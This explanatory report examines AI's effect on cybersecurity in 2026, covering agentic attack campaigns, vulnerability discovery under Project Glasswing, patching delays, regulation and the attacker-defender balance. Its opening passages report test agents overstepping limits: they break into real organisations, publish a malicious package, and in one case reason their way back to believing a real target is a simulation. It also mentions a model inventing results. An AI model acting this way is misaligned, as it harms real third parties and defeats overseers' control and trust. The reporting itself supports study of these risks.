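In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

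The systems were poorly defended. Claude got in through weak passwords and other basic faults, and Anthropic found no sign that it had exploited complex vulnerabilities. The earliest intrusion dated from April, yet neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

The models differed in how they reacted to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The unreleased model stopped. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

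On 4 August, AISI reported an attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project. It had discovered the attempt through its own monitoring. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the tests covered 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's breakdown, in which Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

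The attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026). AISI's agents went out of bounds in 8% of runs, and Anthropic's agents broke into real organisations in about one run in 23,500. These figures measure different things under different conditions. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access without telling them what they were forbidden to do online.

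*Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems during testing. In many of the newly reported cases, agents had only reached publicly available databases and websites. Jack Cable, who helped investigate a separate group of incidents involving government websites, called the hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary". One agent started looking for vulnerabilities after it hit obstacles while searching for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s.

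These accidents provide more evidence about agents' abilities than most criminal cases do, because the developers have records of what their agents did. They are less useful for judging what criminals can do with the same models, since the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers face. But OpenAI's agents found and used zero-days against a real company with no person directing them, and two months later Google had not seen any attacker do this from start to finish.

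### The autumn of 2026

That assessment comes from the September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which also describes the theft of login details that took under six hours. The news site CyberInsider reports that the attacker wanted money and that the theft happened in the second quarter of 2026. Agents managed the search for vulnerable systems, fixed errors as they arose and collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. The techniques were familiar, and Google's researchers were struck mainly by how fast and independently the agents combined them.

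Accounts of this case differ on the agents' role in the initial break-in. ITPro reports that the attackers used agents to break into the cloud system from which they launched the theft. CyberInsider attributes that break-in to the attacker and mentions agents only in later steps. The difference matters because getting in may have been the hardest step. Neither account describes the cloud system's defences.

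On 25 September, another attacker released agents that tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over the following weeks. The agents succeeded at about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). The article relies on a Reuters report on work by outside security researchers, who found that the attacker did nothing further after starting the agents.

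The agents used about $5,000 worth of tokens from DeepSeek and Claude models, or about $4 per website. With a success rate of about 8%, that is about $50 per breach. This is the best available cost estimate for a real campaign, and it is consistent with the low computing costs seen in tests. But it leaves out infrastructure and the attacker's preparation. "Breach" can mean anything from reading one file to controlling a whole network, and Forlini does not report how far the agents got or how well the companies had protected their sites.

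Forlini also describes an October attack on OpenCode, a programming platform. Its founder said an autonomous model had been attacking the platform for 48 hours without a break. The attackers got into some users' accounts and spent their money. The company said 1.4% of its users were affected, and some lost as much as $1,700.

Later that month, the security company TrendAI published an analysis of three servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises it. TrendAI found no evidence that the same people ran all three servers, so it probably studied them together because of their targets.

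Forty-four agents on one server divided up the work of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final report. In a short period in October, they tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. The Hacker News does not report that the agents broke into any of them.

People led the attacks from the other two servers. In one 24-day campaign, the attackers used a language model to plan and build tools. They stole land records, passwords and email from a mapping server that still had its default login. The third operator was an experienced hacker who had run at least six campaigns since January and used AI only to write tools and scripts. TrendAI could not determine which models any of the attackers had used.

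In TrendAI's three cases and in Unit 42's, people who used AI as an assistant had the clearest successes. But the campaign against 1,200 websites suggests that an agent that fails at 92% of its targets can still do a great deal of damage if each attempt costs $4 and the attacker does not care which companies it gets into. TrendAI compared such work to "looking for unlocked doors".

### Published fixes turned into attacks

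On 16 November 2026, Google reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* that an attack system had turned published fixes into exploits with no person involved.

According to Riley's account of Google's findings, the system continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each fix, drafted an exploit when it found a likely flaw, and ran the exploit automatically. Google found the system, along with data from victims, on a server that the attacker had left open to the internet. The attacker seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

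The automation Riley describes ends with running the exploit. The server also contained scripts for guessing passwords, keeping access to websites and removing rival attackers' tools, but a person may have run those. It is also unclear whether the stolen data came from attacks the system carried out alone. The evidence therefore supports the claim that software automated the steps from a fix to an attempted break-in, but does not establish that agents carried out a whole intrusion, including the theft.

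Little is known about the sites' defences, but their owners had probably not installed the latest fixes. The system did not need to find flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on flaws that already have a fix (n-days) than to search for unknown ones (zero-days), because the fix limits how much code the model has to examine.

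Google observed other attackers automating only parts of their work. One used a publicly available agent tool during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another spent late August to early October scanning a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities.

### The rise in exploited zero-days

Google's count of exploited zero-days covers many more attacks than the individual cases, which cannot show how common AI-assisted attacks have become. The count averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026, then reached 22 in August. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing the pace" of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation.

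Some variation is normal. Google's yearly totals average about 8 zero-days a month in 2023 and between 6 and 7 in 2024. The rise to 11 is larger than that variation, and August's count is far outside it. If zero-days became known independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 37 years.

But zero-days are not discovered independently, since one chain can add several to the count. In late August, for example, attackers chained two zero-days in PaperCut's print management software. A few such chains in the same month would make a count of 22 much less surprising.

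AI would account for 14 of August's 22 zero-days if it were responsible for the entire increase since 2025, but the direct evidence supports a much smaller number. The exploit that Google reported in May is the only criminal zero-day described here that a named investigator has linked to AI, and the criminals may never have used it. In the PaperCut case, security researchers used language models to build exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure, but attackers were already exploiting the flaws by then. The case does not show that AI helped anyone find the flaws.

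AI could also have raised the count without helping attackers find zero-days. Defenders who use AI to sort alerts may detect attacks they would once have missed. Software makers have also been using AI to find and fix many more flaws, which gives attackers a reason to use the zero-days they already have before software makers fix them. This second effect should fade as attackers run out of old zero-days, so a count that stayed near 22 for many months would be better evidence that AI was helping them find new ones.

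AI probably explains some of the rise, given when it happened and what models can do in tests. The counts alone cannot show whether AI accounts for a tenth of the rise or half of it. One exceptional month is too little evidence that the higher level will last.

### Who noticed, and who is reporting

How investigators discovered each case affects what the record can reveal about attacks in general.

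| Case | Who found it | What is known about the target's defences |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored campaign | Anthropic, which supplied the model | Not disclosed |
| Zero-day developed with AI | Google, perhaps before anyone used it | No known victim |
| Failed DeepSeek campaign | Unit 42, on the attacker's open server | Logins and settings stopped the agent |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Monitored, but probably slower to respond at weekends |
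| Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic, in old test records | Weak passwords and other basic faults |
| AISI's incident | AISI and a project maintainer | A person read the submitted code |
| Theft in under six hours | Google | Not disclosed |
| 1,200 websites | Outside researchers | Not disclosed |
| Attacks on Japan | TrendAI, on the attackers' open servers | One victim had kept a default login |
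| Fixes turned into exploits | Google, on the attacker's open server | Recent fixes probably missing |

Only Hugging Face clearly discovered a successful intrusion into its own systems. In three of the other cases, investigators learned what had happened because the attackers had left their own servers open to anyone on the internet. Careful attackers rarely do that, so the public record probably overrepresents careless attackers and noisy agents.

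The record probably also misses many attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the group used Claude. The company says it can see only how people use its own models.

Nearly all the investigators sell something that these attacks make more attractive. Google published its November report on the same day as *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Google security product. Unit 42's account of the failed campaign lists Palo Alto Networks products that protect customers against such attacks. AI developers have mixed incentives, because a report of a dangerous attack advertises how capable their models are but can also damage their reputation.

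The most trustworthy details are therefore often those that go against the reporter's interests. Unit 42 had little reason to invent the failure of the agent it was warning about. Anthropic admitted that Claude had made up results, and OpenAI admitted that its staff had let a dangerous test continue after an alert. Claims about speed, scale and autonomy deserve more caution, especially when the reporter does not explain how it measured them.

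Broad statements about how many attackers use AI are even weaker evidence. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That may well be true, but it covers both a criminal who asks a chatbot to translate an email and one who sends agents to attack 1,200 websites.

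## Can defenders use agents to repair and rebuild software faster?

Before the break-in at the dental wholesaler, somebody had found and confirmed the flaw in its home-working server, and the server's maker had written and released a fix. This did not protect the customer records because the wholesaler had not installed the fix.

Agents have made finding flaws much faster, but the later steps still depend on people, who have to check reports, approve changes and take machines out of service. Most of the flaws that Anthropic's models have found and reported in open-source software since April 2026 are still unfixed.

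### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave early access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, to help them secure important software before attackers had a comparable model. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more organisations got access in June, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare.

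Within about a month, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Over 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because its figures come from a survey that only some partners answered.

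Outsiders cannot check the partners' totals or learn how many of the flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without announcing it. Anthropic publishes figures for the open-source scans, and these allow a rough comparison over time. The May figures below for reports and fixes come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

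| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Fixed, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

In April, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. The share was still only 1.7% in November, but that understates their progress because it includes candidates that nobody had reported to them. Anthropic (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. The 12% figure is a better measure of how maintainers are coping, though many of the reports were recent.

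VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, and says that Anthropic added only 15 in two months. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard also counts fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 421 fixes on the dashboard in September, so by that measure maintainers added 208 in the same two months, while the number of candidates grew by nearly 12,000.

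### Why fixes take so long

In May, Anthropic reported that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of about seven and a half each. A lone maintainer with that many reports who took two weeks over each would need 15 weeks, longer than the 90 days the industry usually allows before publishing a flaw's details.

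Checking the candidates is slow too. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or one-sixth, and judged 94.2% of those real. This is strong evidence that the model rarely reports nonexistent flaws in the code that the firms looked at. But "real" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix.

Maintainers also rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Of the findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings, according to Garrity. Professional reviewers had agreed with Claude far more often in Anthropic's earlier check of 198 reports. Maintainers' knowledge of how people use their software may explain part of the gap, but they may also be inclined to play down flaws in their own code.

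Anthropic has been sending reports straight to projects that ask for them, to avoid waiting for outside reviewers. Cornelißen reports that nearly 5,000 unchecked reports had gone out this way by October. Maintainers then have to check the reports themselves. According to VulnCheck, the project behind curl, a data-transfer program, published 34 such reports. Its maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine. The reports may be more useful to projects that have been less closely examined than curl.

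VulnCheck also argues that the findings matter little to attackers, who had exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. But attackers exploit very few vulnerabilities of any kind. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) cites Google's figure of 0.23% for those disclosed in 2026. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about one of the 442. Google and VulnCheck may count exploitation differently, so the comparison is loose, but two cases don't suggest that these flaws are unusually harmless. Besides, the project is meant to fix flaws before attackers can use them.

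In Google's data, flaws found by AI appear more serious than average. Half of the AI-found flaws Google identified let an attacker run code from another machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributes the difference largely to researchers directing their agents at sensitive software.

### When the finder owns the code

Repairs go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw is also responsible for the code. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 as a result of testing Mythos Preview. An earlier search of Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6 found less than a tenth as many. Mozilla has paid engineers and controls its own release schedule, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. A small open-source library that thousands of other programs have copied has none of these advantages.

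Anthropic's scanning product finds flaws and can draft fixes. Companies that used it on their own code, with a weaker model than Mythos Preview, fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Open-source maintainers fixed 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, over a longer period. The flaws may have differed in difficulty, but Anthropic attributes much of the gap to companies not having to rely on volunteers.

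DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested how much software repair AI systems could do without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and produced working patches for 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and patched 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes.

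These results are more than a year old, and today's models would probably do better. But a patch that passes an automatic test may still slow a program down, break a feature that the test does not cover, or leave another way to exploit the same flaw. Maintainers have good reason to read a patch before accepting it, because they will have to maintain the changed code for years. If an agent writes a patch in 45 minutes and the maintainer takes two weeks to review it, a faster agent would barely shorten the total time.

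### AISI searches its own systems

A company's mistakes in setting up its systems can be as dangerous as flaws in the software it buys, and only the company can fix those mistakes. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for such mistakes in a copy of AISI's research platform, which had the same defences as the original but no real data. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

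The engineers first asked models to read the platform's source code. This method was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. It also took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to work out which reports mattered. Many of the reports described deliberate design choices or problems that another protection already dealt with.

AISI got clearer answers by letting agents try to break in, both alone and with a researcher approving each action. Both methods uncovered a mistake that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data through a five-step chain. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the chain for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. One engineer working full-time for the two weeks would have cost more.

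The agents had to show that an attack worked, which removed much of the guesswork about which findings were real. The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. This is a single case, in an organisation with unusually skilled staff. The dental wholesaler could afford the tokens but might not employ anyone who could judge the results.

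### Time to exploit and time to repair

It is tempting to put attackers' and defenders' speeds side by side, but the published figures start and stop the clock at different moments.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's time to exploit | Maker releases a fix | Attackers first use the flaw | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |
| Google's BeyondTrust case | Flaw becomes public | First group uses it | Within 4 days |
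| Anthropic's time to patch | Maintainer learns of the flaw | Maintainer produces a fix | Average of two weeks |
| Verizon's time to full repair | Flaw is known to be under attack | Organisation finishes installing the fix | Median of 43 days in 2025 |

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports a mean time from patch to exploitation of −7 days. The mean is negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers use before a patch exists. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, infers from this that exploitation routinely begins before the patch. That is true of many flaws, but the mean does not show that it is true of most. If attackers exploited four flaws five days after the patch and a fifth 55 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days, yet faster patching would still have helped against four of the five.

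Agents did not cause most of this fall. The mean had already dropped from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

Verizon's annual breach report tracks repairs of the software flaws in CISA's catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. CyberScoop reports that the median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43, while the share fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. Since most of the flaws were never fully fixed, the 43-day median probably covers only those that were. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that the security company Qualys, which supplied repair records to Verizon, starts its own repair curve on the day CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue. Attackers are already using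 the flaw by then. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* adds that these data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so defenders were falling behind before it began.

The BeyondTrust case shows the risk when agents find flaws faster but customers still install fixes at the old speed. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. A customer that took 43 days to install the fix would have been exposed to known attackers for at least 39 of those days.

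That customer would have gained little if an agent had helped BeyondTrust write the fix a week sooner, because attackers may not have known about the flaw until it was disclosed. Attackers can find a flaw by studying its published fix, and some now use software to turn fixes into exploits automatically. Defenders therefore usually gain the most by shortening the time between a fix's release and its installation.

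Agents can help install updates by working out which machines need them, testing them on a copy of the system and preparing a way to undo them. But somebody still has to agree to restart the machines. A hospital cannot switch off a scanner in the middle of a patient's appointment, and a factory may stop its production line only twice a year. A wholesaler might have a warehouse controller whose maker went out of business ten years ago, so no fix will arrive. The wholesaler would have to replace the controller or disconnect it from the rest of the network.

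The number of fixes is also growing. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. At Google's rate of 0.23%, attackers would use about 25 of the August vulnerabilities. Fixing only those 25 would be manageable, but a company has to make an educated guess about which ones they are.

### Replacing old code

Android's gains from Rust came mostly from new code. Rewriting old C and C++ by hand was too expensive for most companies. Anthropic now lists such rewrites among the uses of Mythos Preview, and results with earlier models suggest that agents have made them much cheaper.

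In 2025, the CRUST-Bench benchmark tested models on converting 100 C projects to safe Rust. The best model, OpenAI's o1, succeeded on 15 at the first attempt. By February 2026, Andreas Kling, who leads development of the Ladybird browser, had used Claude Code and Codex to convert part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust. The conversion took about two weeks, and Kling estimated that it would have taken months by hand. Kling decided what to convert and in which order, and required the new version to produce exactly the same output as the old one.

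Agents are well suited to translating a program into another language, such as Rust, because the old program supplies the expected output for any input. An agent can therefore test its work thousands of times without asking anybody. These tests will not reveal mistakes copied from the old program, such as a flaw that lets the wrong person approve a refund.

In an Anthropic experiment from the same month, sixteen agents wrote a C compiler in Rust from scratch, producing about 100,000 lines for just under $20,000 in model usage, or about 20 cents a line. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, but the programs it produced ran more slowly than those from an established compiler with its optimisations switched off. A company replacing an important product would also have to pay to make the new version fast, review it and move customers to it, which could easily cost more than writing it.

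AI-written code can also bring new flaws. The Hacker News quotes an estimate that AI introduced a risky security flaw in roughly 44% of code-generation tasks, and cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode on the dangers of AI-written patches. Such tests tend to use tasks that programmers often get wrong, so the figure does not apply to AI-written programs in general. It is still a good reason to have an agent's code checked independently before it replaces old, well-tested code.

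### Code that comes with a proof

Agents could also write a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. Proving the small seL4 kernel correct was part of an effort that took about 20 person-years. If agents can do most of this work, verification may become practical for ordinary software.

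A benchmark published in September 2025 tested whether models could write code for more than 12,000 specifications and prove that the code met them. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44% in Verus, which works with Rust, and 27% in Lean, which leaves more of the proof to the author. The three sets of tasks differed, so the gaps do not come only from the languages. Most of the tasks were far smaller than a real program.

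In early 2026, Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, used Claude to build a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The Lean version included a proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. It is much more useful than a benchmark exercise. Later automated testing found a memory flaw in the Lean system that runs the code and a crash in a part of the library that had no proof. This fits the pattern researchers had found in earlier verified software.

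People still have to read the specification, because an agent might choose one that is easy to prove but leaves out an important rule. A specification can be much shorter than the code, but people need a clear idea of what the system should do to check it.

### Why makers under-invest

Cheaper tools help only if software makers want to use them. Makers pay for secure design, but their customers suffer most of the losses from an attack. Buyers also find it hard to tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they choose on price and features. A company that spends an extra year on security may therefore lose the market to one that doesn't.

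Suppose rewriting a product's riskiest component would cost its maker $1 million and save customers $5 million. If attacks on the old component would cost the maker only $200,000 in lost sales, the maker earns more by leaving it alone. If agents cut the cost of the rewrite to $100,000, the maker would gain by doing it. Makers would still ignore any improvement that costs more than they stand to lose, however much it would save customers.

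Laws can raise the maker's share of the loss. The most important is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers nearly all hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages.

From 11 September 2026, makers must report any vulnerability in their products that they learn attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. From then, makers must assess a product's risks before they sell it, ship it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide free security updates for its expected lifetime, usually at least five years. Those that break the main rules face fines of up to €15 million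 or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities becomes harder to comply with as agents find more of them. A maker that can scan its whole product for a few thousand dollars will also find it harder to explain why it did not. However, the main requirements do not apply to products put on the market before December 2027 unless the maker substantially modifies them, so they will do little for the wholesaler's old equipment. Volunteers who publish open-source software without selling it are largely exempt, but a company that builds their code into a product is responsible for the whole product, which gives it a reason to help the overloaded maintainers it depends on.

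Other laws are narrower. Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024 and requires makers to state how long they will provide updates. A revised EU directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes it easier for people to claim compensation for harm caused by defective software, including harm caused by a failure to supply security updates. Only individuals can claim under it, so the dental wholesaler could not. The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act, and CISA's secure-by-design pledge is voluntary.

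### A head start for defenders

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model first to selected defenders and only later, with safeguards, to everyone else. Google's Francis deSouza writes in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026) that code should eventually become harder to exploit than ever, but that defenders need to hurry because the transition creates "a critical window of risk". A head start is useful if defenders can find a good part of the vulnerabilities the model can reveal, and fix them and install the fixes, before attackers get a similar model.

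Anthropic widened access step by step. In August 2026, it let business customers see the results of Mythos 5 scans of their code without using the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access that the company set up in October for vetted security professionals. Its models for the general public block most cybersecurity work.

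The Hacker News reports results for these levels on 50 simulated attack tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. At the level meant for defence, they blocked 46. At the level meant for authorised attack testing, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. A company that wants to test its own network the way AISI did would probably need the attack-testing level, where protection depends on Anthropic vetting its customers properly.

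In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The first Glasswing partners had about seven months before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November let anyone download a model of that strength. At the start of November, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asked the public to trust figures it would not support with details. Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding in its ledger so that outsiders can check that the details have not been altered when it eventually releases them. Until then, the fingerprint cannot show that a flaw is real or serious. Keeping unfixed flaws secret is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot yet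 tell how much of the head start the partners used.

Firefox's users probably benefited more from the seven months than the dental wholesaler did, because they got most of the fixes automatically. The wholesaler had to wait for each of its suppliers to release a fix and then had to install it.

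## Does the change favour attackers or defenders?

Anthropic and the security writer Bruce Schneier expect defenders to gain more from AI than attackers in the long run. They disagree about how large the recent advance is, and Schneier worries more about organisations that cannot repair their systems. Others think attackers will stay ahead for years.

### Why defence might win in the long run

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic compare language models to fuzzers, which test software by feeding it huge amounts of random input. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws. They did, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course, because defenders can use them to fix flaws in new code before releasing it, when nobody has installed it and attackers cannot yet exploit it.

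The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds crashes, and a skilled person then has to turn them into attacks. Mythos Preview can do both steps. From a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, it picked out 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of them. The two exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail cost under $1,000 and under $2,000, and each took less than a day. Owners therefore have much less time to install a fix than they did when fuzzers were new.

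Anthropic's prediction is also conditional. Carlini and colleagues write that the advantage will go to whichever side gets the most out of the models, which could be attackers in the short term if AI developers release them carelessly. Anthropic sells its models to defenders, so it has a commercial reason to predict that defence will win, but it had less reason to warn customers that the transition "will be fraught".

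Schneier on Security's *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* gives another reason to expect defenders to catch up. Miessler, a security specialist, argues that whoever knows the most about a target will find its flaws fastest, and that defenders know what their own systems do and which ones matter. Miessler predicts that attackers will have the advantage for three to five years, and for much longer against less advanced defenders. AISI's search of its own research platform supports the argument about inside knowledge, but the timeline is Miessler's personal forecast.

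### Why attackers might stay ahead

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, which summarises a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that agents could increase an advantage that attackers already have. Attackers have usually found and exploited flaws faster than defenders have repaired them, but a shortage of skilled people held attackers back, even in states. The article cites Jon Bateman's analysis of Russian operations in Ukraine, which became much less sophisticated within weeks of the invasion as the attackers used up what they had prepared. With agents, an attacker could target every company in an industry at once.

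Attackers and defenders are both short of skilled people, so agents help both sides. But an attacker can start another agent at any time, while a defender often needs permission to change a system in use. The article concludes that it is "not yet clear precisely" how such agents will shift the balance.

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, makes the stronger claim that better security at the largest companies "does not trickle down". Its examples include county water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts, which run software that nobody has time to update. The claim is too strong for products that update themselves, since a school that uses Firefox gets the same fixes as a bank. It is more convincing for specialised equipment and software that somebody has to update by hand.

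### How large is the advance?

Schneier and David Lie were sceptical of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, comparing it to a film's highlight reel in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security). They noted that Anthropic had not said how often the model reported flaws in sound code, and that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use.

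Outside firms later judged nearly all the findings they reviewed to be real, which answers part of this criticism. Aisle's result is harder to interpret because reproducing a published finding is easier than making a new one. If small public models can do the same work, Mythos Preview was less of an advance, but attackers have also had the ability for longer.

Schneier and Barath Raghavan take a similar view in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They call Mythos "a real but incremental step" and warn that people tend to overlook large changes that arrive in small steps. Even if a model from the previous year could have found the same flaws, one from five years earlier could not have.

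The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, its executive director, Meserole (2026), also told a committee of the US Congress that the newest models continued a long trend rather than making a sudden jump. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%. Meserole adds that AI systems had been finding unknown flaws in real software since 2024. By the summer of 2025, a single Google agent had found about 20.

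A software engineering test is weak evidence about attacks. A jump in ability can also be hard to see in its scores, because they cannot exceed 100%. A score of 93% instead of 87% is only six points higher, but it cuts the failure rate almost in half, from 13% to 7%. Epoch AI saw a jump in models' ability to exploit flaws but less sign of one in their ability to find them, and Meserole's examples of real flaws concern finding them. The most likely explanation is that models got better at finding flaws steadily and at exploiting them suddenly.

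By December 2026, NCSC was describing the change differently, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Stronger models had come out since Meserole spoke in June, but steady growth can also feel like a step change to those who have to respond to it. At AISI's estimated rate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year, so a company that reviews its security every January would face a very different attacker each time. We therefore can't infer much about which side progress helps from whether it is on trend.

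### What happens when both sides search harder

Before language models could do this work, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. They concluded that attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later.

Their model starts with a program that has a fixed number of flaws. The attacker and the defender each find some of them at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it too, so

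zero-days the attacker gets = flaws the attacker finds × (1 − flaws the defender finds ÷ all flaws)

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the defender will probably find only one of the attacker's 10, which leaves the attacker with nine. If each finds 50, the attacker is left with 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is left with nine again, and if both find all 100, the attacker has none. The attacker does best when both sides find half the flaws.

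At first, the attacker and defender rarely find the same flaws, so the defender's work hardly affects the attacker. Eventually the defender finds so many that the attacker knows of few the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the same pattern can arise in a ground invasion, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole border.

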